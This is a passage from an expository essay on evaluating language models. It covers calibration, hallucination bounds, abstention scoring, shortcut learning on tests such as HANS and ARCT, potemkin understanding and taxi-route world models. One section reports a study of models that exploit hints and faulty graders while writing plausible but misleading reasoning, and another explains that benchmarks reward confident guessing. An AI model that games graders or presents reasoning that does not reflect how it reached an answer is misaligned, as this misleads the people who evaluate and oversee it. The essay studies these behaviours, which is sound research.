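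Image classifiers, by contrast, are sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training practice. Developers often keep training image classifiers while accuracy improves, even if the loss on new data is rising, but they usually stop training language models before that loss rises.

### Confidence in a meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the probability of any one string says little about the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling:

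1. They put a question to the model, with five worked examples, and sampled 50 responses at temperature 1.
2. They grouped the responses by meaning. For short mathematical answers they used simple text matching, and otherwise another language model.
3. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%.
4. They checked whether the largest group's answer was correct, and compared confidence with accuracy over many questions.

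The models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral and had between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained math problems, one at grade-school level and the other mostly at competition level. The other two contained trivia and hard factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after reasoning step by step (chain of thought). There were over 650 experiments in all.

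Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A small model that gets most questions wrong can be as well calibrated as a large one that gets most of them right, because its answers vary more. In Brier score terms, both models have good reliability, which does not measure resolution.

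Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which part of the tuning was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one tuned on example responses, both trained with the next-token loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third was also trained on pairs of better and worse responses, a common alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences, and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, which covers only training with losses that reward honest probabilities, but the result comes from a single family of models.

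Chain-of-thought reasoning broke calibration on the mathematics problems even in base models, which became underconfident. For a typical grade-school problem, the most common answer among the 50 was almost always right, but many of the chains of reasoning reached other answers. If 55% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread over different wrong ones, the measured confidence is 55% even though the most common answer is almost certainly correct. This also fits the theory, since a model that needs to work out an answer can't predict it from the question alone. As a check, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be better calibrated.

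Confidence measured in this way can depend on the question's wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" in six wordings and took one response to each. The spread of these answers was a better guide to whether the model was right than the spread of six responses to a single wording. Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to resolution.

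### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known example of post-training damaging calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI plotted the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions against how often those options were correct. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints both charts.

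The cause may be much the same as in Wagner and Abend's coin example, where a model rewarded only for being right does best by always giving its most probable answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to another cause, reviewing evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

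*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an alternative form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. Correct answers earn an extra reward for agreeing with the other answers, and incorrect ones earn it for disagreeing. This makes the model's consistency a better sign of its accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model has to produce such plausible inventions, called hallucinations, at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

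The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a training document at random and set it aside. The chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the training text is exactly the share of documents whose fact appears once. A new document will therefore state a fact missing from the training text with about the same probability. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.
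2. A calibrated model has to give roughly this much probability, in total, to statements it has not seen.
3. Among the unseen statements, the model can't tell true ones from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous.
4. Nearly all of this probability therefore goes to false statements.

With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{rate of invented facts} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

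Here $n$ is the number of documents, each containing at most one fact, and there are at least $e^{s}$ false statements for every true one. Measuring miscalibration means grouping statements by the probability the model gives them and comparing these probabilities with the average true probability in each group.

Suppose 20% of a million posts about lunches each state a fact that no other post states, and there are a million false statements for each true one. For 99% certainty ($\delta = 0.01$), the third term is 0.0003 and the fourth is 0.0062, so a perfectly calibrated model will invent at least 19.3% of the lunches it writes about. With a miscalibration of 0.05 the bound drops to 14.3%, and with a miscalibration of 0.2 it falls below zero and no longer sets a minimum. The 20% is a share of posts, not of distinct facts. If eight posts out of ten state Einstein's birthday and the other two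 each state a different person's, the share is 20%, although two of the three facts appear only once.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. The bound doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places too, so the proof doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store all the titles. Collecting more text may not help with rare facts, because in collections that follow Zipf's law, the fraction of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows.

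Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. A model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that, for a calibrated model with many more false statements than true ones to choose from, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. When birthdays are missing from the training text, sorting them is a guess that is wrong half the time, so nearly all the ones the model writes will be wrong. The same argument covers errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a reasoning model from the same company could.

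The improvement matters for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. That would make the third term of the original formula about 0.82 and the bound useless, whereas the corresponding term in the new version is 2/364. If 20% of 100 million training examples concern a birthday that appears once, a perfectly calibrated base model will get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, with 99% certainty. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of examples whose birthday appears once, so the bound can't be much higher.

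### Testing the bound

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on models whose training facts were controlled. The first experiments trained word-pair models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen exactly once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The invention rate could stay below the share of records seen once because miscalibration also rose.

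Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40% and hardly changed the model's accuracy when asked for a specific fact. The researchers think repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model generates low-confidence statements less often. The two GPT-2 models improved by only 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training, and got worse when it came late.

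Miscalibration doesn't always reduce the number of facts a model invents. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single document. The method made the models less calibrated, and it also made them invent more. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which sets only a minimum, so an uncalibrated model may invent fewer facts than a calibrated one, or many more.

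Das and Srivastava showed in *Innovation* (May 2026) that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from inventing facts. How much it invents depends on how much probability it gives to statements outside its training text, which they call its innovation rate. If the model can't tell true unseen statements from false ones, most of this probability almost certainly goes to falsehoods, because they far outnumber the truths. This holds whether the model spreads the probability widely or concentrates it on a few statements. With a million unseen statements for every fact, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of it goes to falsehoods. More training text doesn't change this as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements.

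The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Scientists often have reason to think some untested hypotheses are more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions almost rule out discoveries, which are true statements outside the training text. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If frontier statements have a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood it produces there, compared with one for every nine falsehoods if the chance is 10%.

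Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. The probability that a calibrated model gives to unseen statements therefore leads to both fabrications and discoveries, and how many of each depends on how well the model can judge plausibility. Mathematical proofs, such as those that OpenAI's models produced in 2026, fall outside Kalai and Vempala's bound because they follow from rules.

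### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests otherwise. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything. It would also be a very poor model of human text, in which people rarely answer a question by admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

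Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models still make things up because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it scores higher if it always guesses. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

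In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. These are the approximate shares of right and wrong answers, calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right, always one answer | Right, abstaining on disagreement | Wrong, always one answer | Wrong, abstaining on disagreement |
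|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Abstaining removed between a third and over two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones. All four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the questions stated how wrong answers would be scored, the method improved every model's score. The experiment supports the claim that a system can avoid many made-up answers by declining to answer. It also shows that checking a model against itself misses some errors, because a model that makes the same mistake twice will not abstain.

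### Calibrated to the text or to the world

A model's probabilities can match how often people write something or how often it is true. If 70% of the documents that discuss a common misconception repeat it, a base model that repeats it 70% of the time is calibrated to the text. A user who reads the 70% as the chance that the claim is true will be misled, because the claim is false.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about calibration to the training text and assumes that this text is true. Kalai and colleagues note that errors copied from real training text can push the rate of falsehoods further above the bound. Nakkiran and colleagues measured models against correct answers, so the calibration they found in base models was to the world, at least on trivia and mathematics. But their theory predicts this only where the correct answers resemble what a model would predict from its training text,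 so they would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

Good calibration on a large set of questions can also hide such misconceptions. Suppose a model gives the popular answer to each of 100 questions, with 80% confidence each time, and that answer is correct for 80 questions and a myth for the other 20. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is 80% confident in each of the 20 myths. An auditor would have to test the myths separately to notice this, just as the medical board in Dwork and colleagues' example had to sort patients by file number.

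The distinction also affects how to read the GPT-4 charts. When Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", they mean calibrated to the text. A model that stops repeating a myth, or admits that it doesn't know a birthday, departs from what people write and becomes more truthful. OpenAI compared GPT-4's probabilities with the correct answers to exam questions, so its charts show a loss of calibration to the world. A model could avoid that loss and still decline to answer some questions, because it needs reliable probabilities to decide when to decline.

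## Reading tests passed by surface cues

Loss and calibration both concern a model's probabilities, but people more often judge a model by its answers to tests designed for people. If it scores as well as a person, they tend to conclude that it read the questions as a person would. In 2019, two researchers in Taiwan examined one such score and found that the model could do almost as well without the questions.

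### The word "not"

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It predicts missing words from the words on both sides, and developers could train it further for a particular task. One such task was the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that lets the reason support the claim. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) gives an example in which the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The options are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first is correct, because people have a real choice only if the other search engines work independently.

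Guessing gives 50% on this test, and people without training average 79.8%. Over 20 runs, BERT's best score was 77% and its median was 71%. These scores surprised Niven and Kao because the items require background knowledge that the test doesn't supply, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples. In an earlier competition, only one system had scored above 60%.

Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the correct answer, and the strongest was "not". In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Someone who followed this rule and guessed on the other items would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. "Not" alone therefore can't explain BERT's score, especially as the cue was right only 52% of the time on the test items. But they also found weaker cues, such as "is", "do" and "cannot", and BERT could learn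 to combine them.

To test how well BERT could do using such cues, Niven and Kao trained it on the assumptions alone, without the claims or reasons. Nobody can tell which assumption completes an argument they haven't seen, but BERT's best run still got 71%. The best run got 75% with the reasons added and 73% with the claims added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the full 77%. Their reasoning is loose, since it compares best runs and assumes that the gains can be added together.

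Their next experiment is more convincing. For each item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which makes the other assumption correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right choice is "All other search engines redirect to Google". Every assumption is now correct once and incorrect once, so a rule that ignores the claim will choose the same assumption both times and score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original kind of item, averaged 50% on this test, and its best run got 53%.

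Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". Their result shows that BERT's score on the original test was no evidence of that ability, but a model with some limited grasp of the original arguments might also have struggled with the mirrored copies. In those copies the reason counts against the claim, which never happens in the original training items. Niven and Kao also give no human score for the copies.

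### Why a similar test can't reveal the cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were in different positions, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

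At least three rules solve the original task. One can go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. For any two rules $f$ and $g$, and questions $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, the difference in accuracy is limited by how often the rules disagree:

$$|\text{accuracy}_D(f) - \text{accuracy}_D(g)| \le \Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) \ne g(x)]$$

The shape rule and the position rule always agree on the original pictures, so they get the same score on any test of such pictures, however long. Developers usually make a test by setting aside a random part of their data, so the test contains the same cues as the training data. Both rules also give right answers on the training data, and the network tends to learn whichever is easier. To tell which rule the network learned, a tester needs pictures on which the rules disagree, such as a star at the top left.

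Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. A program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the picture, which helped its predictions because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports that COVID-19 detectors with leading scores often relied on similar cues, such as medical devices.

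A more powerful model may score higher only because it is better at finding surface cues. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency. A classifier given only each article's topic label got a perfect score, because real and fake articles had different labels. Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, but a simple word-based classifier still scored 0.98 out of 1, mostly from differences in editorial style. A small version of BERT did even better on familiar topics. On new topics, its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones) fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simple classifier. On a separate collection of political claims, none of the models ranked true and false claims much better than chance.

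### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard datasets came from paid workers who read a premise and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier could often recover the label without seeing the premise. It was right on about 67% of the SNLI dataset and 53% of MultiNLI, while guessing would be right on about a third of either. The workers had left clues in the hypotheses, now called annotation artefacts. One clue was negation, because an easy way to contradict a sentence is to write one with "not" or "never" in it.

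Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two such classifiers on human-written hypotheses. They correctly classified 64% and 72% of new human-written hypotheses, and 82% and 88% of those that GPT-4 wrote.

A model may not rely on the surface cues in its data. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on complete sentence pairs and removed the premises from the test. BERT and two of its successors fell to about 35%, the score for always giving the most common label, so their usual scores must have depended on the premises. But a model that uses both sentences can still rely on surface cues.

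*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for one such shortcut, the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. The shortcut correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". In MultiNLI's training data, it gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, an accuracy of 89%.

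McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, judging by word overlap, or by a narrower version of that rule, gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. BERT and three other models, all with high scores on MultiNLI, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. A model confused by the sentences might guess, but it would have no reason to be wrong nine times out of ten, so these scores are better evidence of a shortcut than scores near 50% would be. BERT did somewhat better on certain patterns, getting 39% on one that involved "and", so it didn't always follow the rule. The failures also became less severe when McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, which suggests that the training data was a large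 part of the problem.

### Defining a concept and using it

Developers trained those models on one dataset at a time, while current models learn from far more varied text and answer many kinds of questions without further training. We need separate evidence to tell whether current models have the same weakness.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the question of why exams work for people. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for any $f$ in $F_h$,

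$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, but the same holds for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If they don't, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. In one example, GPT-4o produced a correct explanation of an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly labeled its own words as not rhyming.

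"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models of the time on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. Where a model had given a correct definition, the failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification rate is on a scale where guessing counts as 1, so the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong.

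A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises this scaling for making the numbers look bigger. (The post halves all three rates, but according to the paper's caption only the classification rate was doubled.) Its main objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. This is a serious gap, since they claim that people who can define a concept don't fail in this way. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did.

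Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about definitions. They tried a stricter keystone, which also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. They also had models write examples of a concept and then judge whether the examples fitted it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in about 1.5%. Because self-contradiction varied so much among models of the same period, the overall rates can't be carried over to the models of late 2026.

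### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even the right answer, "drive", is ambiguous. A model may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may just default to driving as the safe answer. One can tell which by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking makes more sense.

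Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs. The two versions differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", which removes a hidden constraint (a couch is too heavy to carry) and reverses the best choice. Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses that action when the constraint is gone. Its selectivity is

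$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 100% on the usual kind of test, which contains only the first versions, but has zero selectivity. These are the results for four of the ten models and for the human raters who checked the questions.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
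| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the first versions but ranked only fourth for selectivity. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so the usual score overstated their performance. But none had a selectivity near zero, so they all took some account of the constraint. The human figures are probably too high, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

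They also asked seven open-weight models about the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for driving rose with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, with a roughly constant shift towards driving. Distance wouldn't matter if a model treated the car's presence as a requirement. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer for the car wash, but its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. It seems to have weighed the constraint against the distance, as the others did, and to have been right because it leaned more towards driving to begin with.

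### Answers that come before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader might hope to spot a shortcut there. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave small models, with three and four billion parameters, several opportunities to cheat. In some prompts, a note said a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In some of the training, each question's index number was its answer, or the grader accepted any multiple of five. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if it was correct with the hint and wrong without it, or if only the faulty grader accepted it.

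The written reasoning often looked plausible, so Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the model's probabilities for its final answer were after each step. In shortcut responses, the model tended to be confident near the start, before it had written the steps meant to lead to the answer. In ordinary responses, its confidence rose more gradually. On mathematics problems, a random shortcut response showed more early confidence than a random ordinary one 78% to 93% of the time. The signal was weaker for code. Early confidence doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, because it may also know the answer to an easy question immediately. The stronger evidence in each case is that the model's answer fails without the hint.

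### Right once and right every time

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely get an easy question wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. They gave 18 models each of the 544 prompts six times. They then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries, four on each version of a question.

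The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a prompt had to be right, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Some drop is unavoidable. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did better because its mistakes recurred on the same few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model always got wrong, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

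Few of these errors look like BERT's. Only 8% of the wrong answers fitted a familiar version of the question, such as the textbook answer to a riddle with its key condition changed, or accepted a false premise. About 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting partly hidden objects. Another language model sorted the errors, so these shares are approximate. Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the score for all 16 answers from 55% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

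The rates show that a model's success on one version of a question doesn't guarantee success on the next, even when the model clearly has the ability. Each of the top five models solved at least one version of every question. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

### People take shortcuts too

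One reply is that people also rely on cues. Geirhos and colleagues mention a student who passes a history exam by memorising the chapter, and rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. People are also inconsistent. According to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people give the same answer to reworded versions of a values question about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so every time.

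Human raters got 91% of the original questions in Humanity's First Exam right, below the best models' single-try scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that people found hardest. No one tested people on the variants, but if their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The top five models' drop from an average of about 97% to 86% is therefore no evidence that they are less reliable than people. People and models differ more clearly in which types of question they get wrong, since their accuracy across types was negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects was among the types people did best on and the models did worst on.

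When a rote learner or BERT passes a test by using a shortcut, the score is poor evidence of ability. Since people use shortcuts too, using one doesn't show that a model is unlike a person. Teachers know the usual shortcuts students take and can write exams that block them, but a model may take one that no student would think of.

Another reply is that a model may fail an altered question because the alteration was bad. This does happen. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 question families after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Li and colleagues found that only four of 100 pairs in one of their earlier tests met the standard they later set for a minimal edit. They also tried an automatic grader. When they gave it the constraint from the original question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered questions as wrong. It made no mistakes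 when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

Researchers can check for such problems. Li and colleagues had people confirm that each edit reversed the best choice. They also added an irrelevant clause to some questions, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover, which changed the models' scores by at most 0.023. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared in the constructions their test needed at least 50 times in the training data, so that no model would fail for lack of vocabulary.

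### What a controlled change can show

A score is an estimate of how often a model will be right on more questions of the same kind. A controlled change can test an explanation of why it is right, because different rules predict different results:

| If the model | Then the result should be |
|---|---|
| Ignores the claim | 50% on Niven and Kao's mirrored test |
| Assumes that shared words mean implication | 0% on the half of HANS where this is false |
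| Ignores the hidden constraint | Zero selectivity on Li and colleagues' pairs |

If a model's result differs clearly from the prediction, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The ten models' selectivity, for example, rules out the explanation that they ignored the constraints altogether. A matching result makes the explanation more likely, but another rule might predict the same result.

Testers can vary only the cues they think of, so a model that passes every pair may still be using a cue that all the pairs share. The altered questions may also end up in its training data after enough publicity. Controlled changes to the input provide only behavioural evidence. They can show that an answer depends on a constraint, or whether directions for a taxi route still work when a street is closed, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out which internal computation produces the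 answer.

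## The taxi model and its map of Manhattan

Researchers have trained models on taxi routes instead of English to find out whether a model that predicts text also learns about the world the text describes. The routes describe a street map, so researchers can check what a model has learned against the real streets. In 2024, one group tested such models on detours and concluded that the models had no coherent map of Manhattan. In September 2026, another group looked inside one of those models and found an accurate map.

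### Legal moves without a board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, introduced the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model could ignore the game and always give each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 high, and each is equally likely to hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, the chance that no column is full is $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%. Its moves are therefore legal in over 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

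Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose possible next moves are exactly the legal ones in every state must also generate exactly the legal games. This doesn't hold approximately, since a model of Connect-4 can be almost perfect at naming legal moves without coming close to representing the board.

### Continuations that separate two states

Vafa and colleagues study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Connect-4, the state is the number of discs in each column. For a taxi, it is the current intersection and the destination. Each state $q$ has a set $L(q)$ of all legal continuations. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two different states have different sets, as long as the list of states has no redundant entries. But the difference may only appear in long continuations.

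Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has room for three more discs on one board and five on the other. Every column is open on both boards, so the same next moves are legal on each. Dropping four consecutive discs into the first column distinguishes the boards because it is legal only on the second. In one example in the paper, the shortest sequence that distinguishes two boards has four moves, but about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

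The sequences that matter are those that stay legal from both states until their last move, which is legal from only one. Vafa and colleagues call this set the boundary:

$$B(q_1, q_2) = \{a_1 \dots a_k \in L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2) : a_1 \dots a_j \in L(q_1) \cap L(q_2) \text{ for all } j < k\}$$

They built two tests on this idea. In both, a continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

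The compression test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects even one token, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test takes two routes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to different states. If $L^m(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after route $s$, then

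$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B(q_1, q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1, q_2)|}$$

Recall is the share of the real boundary that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is real. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts every continuation after every game, so it has a recall of zero but always passes the compression test. A good score on one test therefore means little without a good score on the other.

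### Good directions and failed detours

Vafa and colleagues took pick-up and drop-off points from records of Manhattan taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SE", and an end marker. There were three training sets:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, or 120 million tokens.
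- Noisy shortest paths, with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic: 31 million routes, or 1.7 billion tokens.
- Random walks: 91 million routes, or 4.7 billion tokens.

The researchers trained a separate transformer on each set. The models gave valid directions between new pairs of points 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the true shortest path. The models also did well on two existing checks: whether the most probable next turn was legal, and whether a probe could read the current intersection from the last layer's activations. They did much worse on the new tests.

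| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model scores 1 for compression when continuations are only one turn long, but 0.50 when they are full length.

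To picture what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of each model's routes. Their program added a false street only when a route made a turn that the real streets didn't allow. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

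They then tested detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. This is the share of routes that were still valid:

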